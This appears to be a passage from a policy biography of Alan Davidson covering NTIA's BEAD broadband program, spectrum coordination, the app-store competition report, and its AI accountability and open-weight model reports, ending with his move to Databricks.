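There was a good engineering argument for preferring fiber. The owner of a fiber line can often make it much faster by replacing the equipment at each end, without digging up the cable, while customers of a wireless or satellite network share its limited capacity. But fiber to a remote farmhouse can cost many times as much as a satellite dish. The program therefore favored better networks over ones that were cheaper and possibly quicker to build, even though its first purpose was to reach people who had no broadband.

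Congress created much of the difficulty over prices by requiring a low-cost plan while barring NTIA from regulating rates. When Senator Mike Lee asked how he would reconcile the two, Davidson said he would need to consult NTIA's staff and the states. He told Blunt that a low-cost plan set state by state was not the same as "across-the-board rate regulation." Cruz overstated his case when he said Congress had never approved such requirements, since the low-cost plan is in the statute. But NTIA's notice offered the states a model plan at $30 a month, which made the rule look more like price-setting than it had to.

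The labor conditions had less support in the law. NTIA told states to choose among applicants partly by how they treated their workers. Evan Feinman, who ran BEAD under Davidson, later saw "no particular reason" for the labor requirements, according to the headline of Broadband Breakfast's *Feinman* article.

Davidson called the Republican attacks "election-year politics" in October 2024, as Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Head Calls GOP Criticism of BEAD 'Election-Year Politics'* (2024) reported. He cited the Rural Digital Opportunity Fund, a subsidy program the FCC set up during the first Trump administration, as an example of what to avoid. The FCC had auctioned those subsidies in 2020 using the old maps. Many winning bidders later defaulted or failed the FCC's review, and the addresses they had bid for did not get the promised service.

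This is a reasonable defense of the time NTIA spent on maps, challenges and state plans. In 2021 Davidson had promised to get the money out "both quickly and carefully," and the FCC's experience showed why care was needed. The argument is a weaker defense of the conditions on labor and prices, which had little to do with whether a company could build the network it had promised.

### The 2025 changes and the program today

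Feinman left NTIA in March 2025. In an interview, he suggested that the new commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had pressed him to give low-orbit satellites a larger role, as Randall reported in *Broadband Communities*. The largest such network is Starlink, owned by Elon Musk's SpaceX, and at Roth's hearing Senator Maria Cantwell raised a possible conflict of interest. She also asked NTIA to let states go ahead with their existing plans, naming Delaware, Nevada and Louisiana as ready to build.

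In June 2025 NTIA withdrew the preference for fiber and the labor and climate conditions. It told every state, including the three that had finished their plans, to hold another round of bidding, called the "Benefit of the Bargain" round, and to choose mainly on cost.

NTIA (2025) reported that more providers took part in the new round and put up more of their own money, and that taxpayers would save at least $18 billion. It also listed "Every American connected to broadband" among the results, but construction had barely begun, so this could only describe the plans. Feinman worried that the plans might not reach everyone, citing a report from Minnesota that nearly a third of the state's locations had attracted no bids, even from satellite companies.

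In May 2026, almost a year after the rule changes, NTIA announced that Nebraska had connected its first household through BEAD, one of the program's first connections, according to Route Fifty's *Feds praise BEAD's progress, but others aren't convinced* (2026). On August 25, Roth announced that NTIA had approved all 56 final proposals. In early September, California and Illinois were still waiting for a further approval from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, another Commerce Department agency.

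Hearn (2026) reported in *NTIA Roth's Celebrates Major Policy Victory* that Virginia's plan, for example, would connect more than 85,000 locations, save more than $930 million and bring in nearly $430 million in matching funds. If NTIA measured the savings against the original $1.48 billion, the federal share is about $550 million, or roughly $6,500 per location. The matching funds would then cover over two-fifths of the total cost, well above the required quarter.

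Nationally, about $21 billion, half the program, remained after the states' plans. Roll Call's *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants* (2026) reported that Roth attributed this to the switch to the cheapest options. Some of the difference may have come from elsewhere, since the allocations dated from 2023 and private companies and other programs had kept building. It will take some years to find out whether the savings were worthwhile, which depends largely on how well the cheaper networks handle growing data use and on their monthly prices.

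Members of both parties spent much of 2026 asking what would happen to the leftover money. Roth told a House subcommittee in June that guidance would arrive "this summer," according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026). On September 3 NTIA announced another round of construction grants for addresses that earlier rounds had missed, for example because the FCC had since corrected its map or a provider in another program had defaulted. The round could use up to $2.4 billion, according to an estimate in Neenan's *FBA, Benton Pleased By New BEAD Round, Electric Co-ops Want 'Course Correction'* (2026). NTIA left other uses to later guidance. Participants in its listening sessions that spring had suggested digital literacy, devices and help with bills.

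States received their lists of eligible addresses on November 6 and have about three months to handle challenges, as Neenan reported in *States Receive BEAD Cleanup Round Locations* (2026). The whole process should take nine months, so the last of these grants will probably come in the summer of 2027.

The restart makes it hard to judge Davidson's record on the pace of the rollout. Some states might well have connected homes in 2025 under his rules, but most had not submitted a final plan when he left.

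### The National Spectrum Strategy

NTIA shares responsibility for spectrum with the FCC, which manages the frequencies that federal agencies do not use. The two have to cooperate when a company's signals might interfere with an agency's work, and they had recently done this badly with the C-band, a set of frequencies that the FCC auctioned for 5G phone service. After the auction, the Federal Aviation Administration warned of interference with aircraft equipment, and AT&T and Verizon had to delay their launch. Davidson called the dispute "a prime example" of failed coordination and promised that NTIA would act as an impartial referee. Mike O'Rielly, a former FCC commissioner, doubted that a confirmed administrator would be enough, because other agencies could still go around NTIA unless the White House gave it real authority.

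In February 2022 Davidson and the FCC's chairwoman, Jessica Rosenworcel, set up regular high-level meetings, and the two agencies soon began revising their coordination agreement for the first time in 20 years. The Biden administration's National Spectrum Strategy, released in November 2023, committed NTIA and other agencies to study 2,786 megahertz of spectrum in five bands for possible new uses. These included frequencies just above 3 gigahertz, where the military operates radars, and a large block between about 7 and 8.4 gigahertz. The strategy also called for a regular long-term planning process and a national testbed for dynamic sharing, in which several users take turns on the same frequencies as they become free. Davidson told an industry conference in October 2024 that NTIA was "on track" with the first commitments, according to Communications Daily's *NTIA's Davidson Defends Administration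 Progress on BEAD and Spectrum Strategy* (2024). But the commitments were mostly to study spectrum and didn't require any agency to give up frequencies, while wireless companies wanted a schedule of auctions.

### App stores and Davidson's past at Google

In February 2023 NTIA published a report on competition among mobile apps, which President Biden had ordered in 2021. NTIA (2023) called Apple and Google gatekeepers. Most people can get apps only through the two companies' stores, and developers have to accept technical limits and slow, opaque reviews. NTIA recommended that users be able to install apps from other stores or directly from the web, choose their own default apps, and delete or hide preinstalled ones. It also wanted to stop the companies from unfairly favoring their own apps and from forcing developers to use their payment systems. Most of these changes would probably require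 new laws or antitrust cases.

The usual objection is that a controlled store protects users from harmful apps. NTIA accepted that the stores could offer tighter security, but concluded that their drawbacks far outweighed their benefits and that a more open market could still protect privacy and security. Davidson had faced this issue in 2011, when senators questioned him about Android apps and location data. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023), a business lobby, saw the growth of the app market as evidence that competition was already healthy, and accused NTIA of trying to revive bills that had failed in the previous Congress.

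Davidson told reporters that the two companies' practices did "real potential harm for consumers," according to Axios' *Biden admin report criticizes Apple, Google app stores* (2023). He also said that the Open App Markets Act, one of the failed bills, would address many of NTIA's recommendations. Critics saw a conflict of interest in this. Davidson had been a registered lobbyist for Google from 2007 to 2010, and NTIA was one of the agencies he lobbied. Fox News pointed out that the bill threatened Apple more than Google, because Android already let people install apps from outside Google's store. Apple had also earned more from apps in 2020, about $72 billion to Google's $38 billion.

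An NTIA spokesperson rejected the criticism, telling Fox News that the agency only advises on policy, that it had not endorsed any bill, and that the report criticized both companies. The Revolving Door Project, which opposes the movement of executives into government, called the report "an encouraging push for greater competition" in *The Corporate Revolvers Who Hurt the Biden Admin* (2024). But it asked what Davidson would do if an NTIA policy hurt a former employer more than its competitors.

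Neither Fox News nor the Revolving Door Project mentioned a recusal. Davidson had told the Senate that he would resolve any conflicts under an ethics agreement with the Commerce Department. The Biden administration's ethics pledge also restricted appointees from working on certain matters involving their employers of the previous two years. Davidson had left Google about a decade earlier, but his connection to Mozilla was more recent, and Mozilla had a clear interest in the subject because Firefox competes with the browsers that Apple and Google install on their phones. But the pledge covered matters involving specific parties, such as a contract or a lawsuit, and probably did not extend to a general policy report.

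## AI accountability and open-weight models at NTIA, and the move to Databricks

Before he joined NTIA, Davidson advised Credo AI, a company that sells software for overseeing AI systems. Credo AI lists him as a past policy advisor without giving dates, but a copy of his LinkedIn profile on Icebreaker puts the role between June and December 2021.

At NTIA, Davidson had much less power over AI than over broadband. The agency could attach conditions to billions of dollars in BEAD grants, but it could not license an AI model, demand test results or fine a developer. It could ask the public for evidence, publish a report and advise the president. It did this twice under him, first on how to hold AI companies accountable and then on whether they should be free to publish models that anyone can download.

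### AI accountability

In April 2023 NTIA published a request for comment, a notice in which an agency asks the public for written answers to its questions. It asked what tests companies should run before and after they deploy an AI system, whether the government should require audits or licenses, and what it could learn from regulation in other fields. NTIA received more than 1,440 comments, about 1,250 of them from individuals and 175 from organizations (Goodman, 2024). An NTIA employee read every one. Ellen Goodman was the principal author of the *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report*, which came out in March 2024.

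The report describes accountability as a chain from information to evaluation to consequences. Developers document how they built a system, what data they used and where it performs badly, and they give outsiders suitable access to it. Independent evaluators then check the developers' claims and test whether the system meets basic standards. If it fails, regulators, courts or customers can hold the developer responsible.

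Suppose a hospital buys a system that, according to its developer, detects a disease equally well in men and women. An auditor needs test data and access to the system to check this claim. If the audit shows that the claim is false, the hospital could cancel the contract, a patient could sue, or a regulator could step in. But if none of them can act on the audit, the developer has little reason to fix the problem. Davidson had sought similar access and outside review in 2000, when he asked the FBI to let independent experts examine Carnivore's source code.

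The report made eight recommendations. Federal agencies should write guidelines for AI audits and auditors, standardize what companies disclose, perhaps with plain-language labels like those on food, and work out how existing liability law applies to AI. They should also fund the staff, test data, computing power and research needed for good evaluations. The most demanding recommendation was to require independent evaluations of systems that pose a high risk to people's rights or safety, in some cases before release as well as afterward. Some agencies could already do this, but others would need new powers.

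The last two recommendations concerned the government itself. It should develop expertise that applies across sectors, and might keep national registries of high-risk systems, harmful incidents and audits. It should also require its contractors and grantees to manage their AI responsibly, which was probably the easiest recommendation to carry out because the government already sets terms for the companies it pays.

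Davidson argued for audits more bluntly than the report did, which recommended requirements only "as needed" and "in some circumstances." "The government ought to require independent audits of the highest risk AI systems," he told reporters, according to Roll Call's *US agency calls for audits of AI systems to ensure accountability* (2024). He gave the example of systems that directly affect people's physical safety or health.

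Davidson compared these audits to the ones that public companies undergo every year. The comparison explains the idea well, but financial auditors check a company's books against accounting principles that the whole profession accepts. AI auditors had nothing similar in 2024, and NTIA acknowledged in the report that the standards needed much more work. If the government had immediately required audits, a company could have hired a lenient auditor and advertised the result. But companies also have little reason to develop good standards until somebody requires audits, so it made sense for NTIA to recommend both better standards and required audits. NTIA was less convincing when it told policymakers that they could consider the recommendations independently, since the accountability chain in its report depends on having all the parts.

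### Open-weight models and marginal risk

The second report came out of President Biden's executive order on AI of October 30, 2023, which required the Commerce Department to consult the public, through NTIA, and report to the president on the risks and benefits of letting anyone download the weights of powerful models. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training that determine how it responds to a prompt. Many developers keep the weights of their best models private and let people use the models only through a website or a paid connection. Others, including Meta and the French company Mistral, have published weights.

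The question was pressing because a developer cannot take back published weights. People can copy them, run them where the developer cannot monitor their use, and retrain them for other purposes. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) cited an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. Open weights also have large benefits. A hospital can use an open-weight model without sending patient records to an outside company, and academics can study models they could not afford to train.

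NTIA asked for comments in February 2024 and received 332. Many commenters urged it to focus on marginal risk. In a comment published by Stanford University's AI institute (Stanford HAI, 2024), researchers defined this as how much open models increase risk compared with closed models or older technologies such as search engines. Davidson had adopted the idea by March, telling a panel that NTIA had already learned to focus on "the marginal or differential risks and benefits of open weights," according to CDO Magazine's *NTIA Seeks Feedback on Risks and Benefits of Open-Weight AI Models*.

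The idea amounts to a subtraction:

marginal risk = risk if the weights are public − risk that already exists from closed models and other tools

An open model poses almost no marginal risk when it gives instructions that anyone can find with a search engine, even if those instructions are alarming. The marginal risk may be large if people can remove the model's safeguards and get help they could not get anywhere else.

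NTIA applied the same test to benefits. It added that any policy restricting weights should consider only what future models would add to those already public, because a restriction cannot undo past releases. This is logical, but each release raises the baseline for the next, so a series of models could each add a little risk while the total grows a great deal. NTIA warned that the existence of unsafe models does not make it wise to release another, but its test does not measure the cumulative increase.

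The evidence in 2024 was thin by this standard. NTIA found that no model, open or closed, gave people more help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons than they could get from public information on the Internet. It expected phishing and similar deception to be hackers' most significant use of open models in the near term, but could not tell how much difference the models would make. NTIA concluded that the evidence did not justify restrictions at the time, but it did not rule out future restrictions.

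NTIA therefore advised the government to monitor the risks. It rejected an immediate ban partly because outside researchers learn about the dangers of AI by examining open models, so banning them would have cut off some of the evidence needed to judge whether a ban was justified. It also rejected a hands-off policy, which would have left the government unprepared if the risks grew.

### How the monitoring would work

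The government would start by collecting evidence. It would test leading models, support outside research, and keep a list of specific risks, each with indicators that officials could measure. Evidence about closed models mattered too, because open models usually catch up with them. NTIA called the lag between the two the "policymaking runway," the time the government has to prepare once a dangerous ability appears in a closed model. Commenters' estimates of the lag ranged from about six months to a year and a half. Stability AI, which develops open models, argued that it had already shrunk from about 28 months to between eight and ten.

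Officials would then evaluate the evidence by comparing the indicators with thresholds set in advance. NTIA warned against relying on a model's size. The executive order covered models with at least tens of billions of parameters, or weights, but the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 beat the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on several benchmarks.

If a risk crossed its threshold, the government would consider restricting access to a class of models or intervening elsewhere, for example by controlling dangerous materials or improving phishing filters.

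An appendix to the report illustrates this with a weapon that someone might build with a model's help. The two indicators are how much training the person would still need and how hard the materials are to buy. If only someone with a specialized doctorate could build it, with materials from a heavily regulated supplier, the government would do nothing. If a master's degree were enough and the materials had no legal restrictions, it would consider restricting the models or the materials. If an average adult could build it even with heavily regulated materials, the only option listed is to restrict the models. NTIA meant the thresholds only as an illustration, but the example shows that it took the possibility of restrictions seriously.

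### Objections from both sides

Some people worried that releases would be irreversible and that the evidence would come too late. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security gave the example of Evo, a model trained on genetic sequences. Less than a month after its release, someone had retrained it on the protein shells of a class of viruses that infect humans. Others can therefore add a dangerous ability that a developer left out of a model. The center thought the risk was grave enough for the government to have export controls ready, but did not want them imposed immediately.

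NTIA conceded that proof of a danger might appear only after a model was public. Its answer was for officials to watch the best closed models and act before open ones caught up. This plan is reasonable for chatbots but works less well for biology. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told NTIA that academic labs develop most biological design tools and publish them openly, so there may be no closed version to give a warning. Even with a warning, eight months is a short time for officials to confirm a danger, agree on a response and find the legal authority to act. NTIA admitted that the government could not yet monitor many of these risks or respond to them effectively.

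Others objected to keeping restrictions even as an option. The Center for Data Innovation (2024), a think tank, compared open models to encryption and argued that restrictions would slow innovation and make American companies less competitive without reducing the risks. Davidson had made much the same argument about encryption in 1999. Some commenters added that the First Amendment protects the publication of weights, as some courts have held for software code.

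NTIA responded that the government should restrict weights only if it had significant evidence and the marginal risks substantially outweighed the benefits. It said the government should also consider whether it could deal with a risk better later, when someone tries to use the model to cause harm. NTIA accepted that American restrictions would achieve little if other countries kept publishing comparable models.

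It was right not to promise more than this. The history of encryption is good evidence that export controls fail once foreign products are just as strong. But encryption mostly helped criminals hide what they were doing, whereas a sufficiently capable model might help them do something they could not otherwise do, so a policy that was right for encryption could be wrong for such a model.

### The reports after January 2025

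President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on January 20, 2025, the same month Davidson left NTIA. The revocation ended the program the reports were meant to inform. It did not cancel either report, because both were only advice and NTIA had begun its accountability work six months before the order existed.

The new administration took a similar position on open models, but was more enthusiastic about them. Its July 2025 AI Action Plan called on the government to encourage open models and asked NTIA to bring people together to help small and medium-sized businesses adopt them.

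The government also set up part of the monitoring. NTIA had counted on the AI Safety Institute at the National Institute of Standards and Technology to test leading models. In June 2025 the administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and that September the center published a comparison of open-weight models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with leading American models. This was close to the comparison of open and closed models that NTIA had recommended. It is less clear whether any agency keeps the list of risks and thresholds that officials were supposed to use to decide when to act.

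NTIA gained a new role in AI policy after Davidson left. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to identify state AI laws that it considered too burdensome. NTIA was to deny states with such laws some of the money left over from BEAD, as far as the law allowed.

By 2026 the argument had turned to Chinese models. SiliconANGLE reported that the Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese AI labs on its Entity List, which would have effectively stopped American companies from using their models without a license. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later said that the White House could impose sanctions on Chinese labs that release open-weight models. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) quoted Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former technology adviser in the Biden White House, as saying that losing access to all the Chinese models would be a "big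 problem for doing research."

In July 2026, 25 companies and organizations, including Microsoft, Meta and Davidson's former employer Mozilla, signed an open letter against premature restrictions on open-weight models, published as NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They acknowledged that open weights carry "real and distinct risks," but argued that defenders need models as capable as those that attackers use. In a reply published by Anthropic, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had never advocated a ban and that open models without dangerous capabilities were a public good. But he doubted that wide access would always help defenders more than attackers, and feared that in biology it would help attackers more.

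This is largely the disagreement that NTIA left open in 2024. The agency's finding that no model gave significant help with weapons now does little to resolve it, because the finding was about far weaker models. The monitoring NTIA proposed would have been useful, since neither the letter's general case for openness nor Amodei's general worry about biology can show whether a particular model is safe to release.

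### Databricks

Davidson is now Head of Government Affairs at Databricks, which sells a platform that companies use to manage their data and build AI systems. A copy of his LinkedIn profile on Icebreaker gives his start date as June 2025, but the company's biography of him has no date. The profile lists "Open source AI" among his specialties, while his Credo AI biography had listed "Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence."

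Databricks filed comments in NTIA's open-weight consultation in 2024. It had an interest in the outcome, since it released its own open-weight model, DBRX, that March. It argued that the benefits of open models substantially outweighed the marginal risks and that the government should allow open weights "even at the frontier level," according to the Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA’s AI Open Model Weights RFC*. The company wanted regulation of highly capable models to focus on consumer-facing and high-risk uses and to place the duties mainly on whoever deploys the model.

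Many other companies and nonprofits also opposed restrictions, and NTIA's report quoted Databricks alongside them. NTIA agreed with Databricks that the government should not restrict open weights at the time, but it kept the option of doing so later and wanted some closed models audited before they reached users.

Davidson's most visible work on AI policy at Databricks has been moderating a panel at the company's 2026 Data + AI Summit. The speakers included Matt Perault, head of AI policy at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Bruce Mehlman, founder of Mehlman Consulting. Databricks has also hired Mehlman's firm to lobby, and reported $60,000 in spending across two filings, according to Congress.wiki's *Databricks, Inc*. The company's stated aim in the filings is rules that support AI innovation, adoption, competition and productivity.

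The description of the panel in Databricks' *Navigating the Realities of AI Policy* identifies a "Deregulation Paradox" in which the federal government is dismantling AI rules while the states write and enforce more of their own. State and federal legislators introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025, and the federal government is trying to override state laws. The description is unsigned, so it is better evidence of the company's concerns than of Davidson's opinions. The states have stayed active. Axios reported that in July 2026 OpenAI endorsed a Massachusetts bill on the safety of the most advanced models, weeks after Anthropic endorsed a stricter version.
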